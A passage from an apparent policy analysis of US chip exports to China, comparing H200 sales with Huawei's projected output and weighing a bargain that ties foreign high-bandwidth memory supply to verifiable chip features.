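By these figures, the American offer of 2026 was generous. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the 750,000 H200s Chinese companies could have bought would have equalled about 85 percent of Huawei's output for the year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of all the computing power available to China: 2.7 million H100-equivalents from counting chips, and 2.8 million from adding up the work they do. The author accepts that both could be wrong, but if they are right, the H200s would have increased China's total by more than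 a quarter.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a larger sale of 3 million H200s in one year, and calculates that China could not produce that much computing power until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The paper opposes such sales, but Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei is broadly consistent with that estimate.

But Beijing's reported import quota would have kept out at least 550,000 of the H200s that Washington had licensed, equal to more than half of Huawei's annual output. If China limits imports of American chips even when the sales place no restrictions on its AI, it is unlikely to open its own chips to inspection to get more American ones.

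That choice was easier while Chinese companies had other ways to use American technology. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, lists three: smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese developers use for distillation. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved against all three. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects Chinese models to trail American ones by up to nine months, while Parekh puts the earlier gap at three to six. Legal access is therefore probably worth more to China in December than it was in the summer, though Beijing may conclude that it was right not to depend on the United States.

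American leverage is likely to be strongest in 2027 and 2028, after the foreign memory has run out and before Chinese factories can replace it. On optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still fewer than Nvidia but enough to make a bargain much less attractive. The tamper-resistant meter that Ansari describes would come too late for a bargain in 2027 or 2028. If chip companies began work on it now, they would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and would need about four more years to get it into enough chips. An early bargain would have to rely on registries, location checks, billing records and visits, which already exist.

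The United States could also offer access to foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Beijing wants more than finished chips. Huawei is short of HBM, so it could build more of its own chips with foreign supplies. Suppliers could make each delivery conditional on Huawei adding agreed features to the chips that used the memory. Nuclear safeguards already work somewhat like this, since India's agreement covers even plutonium made from Indian uranium if the reactor is under inspection. Memory also resembles reactor fuel, because Huawei would need a new supply for each year's production.

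It would be a very large concession. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had ten times as much foreign HBM as Chinese HBM in 2028, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. If the features failed, or Huawei learned to remove them, the United States would have helped its main competitor produce that much more computing power and could not take the chips back.
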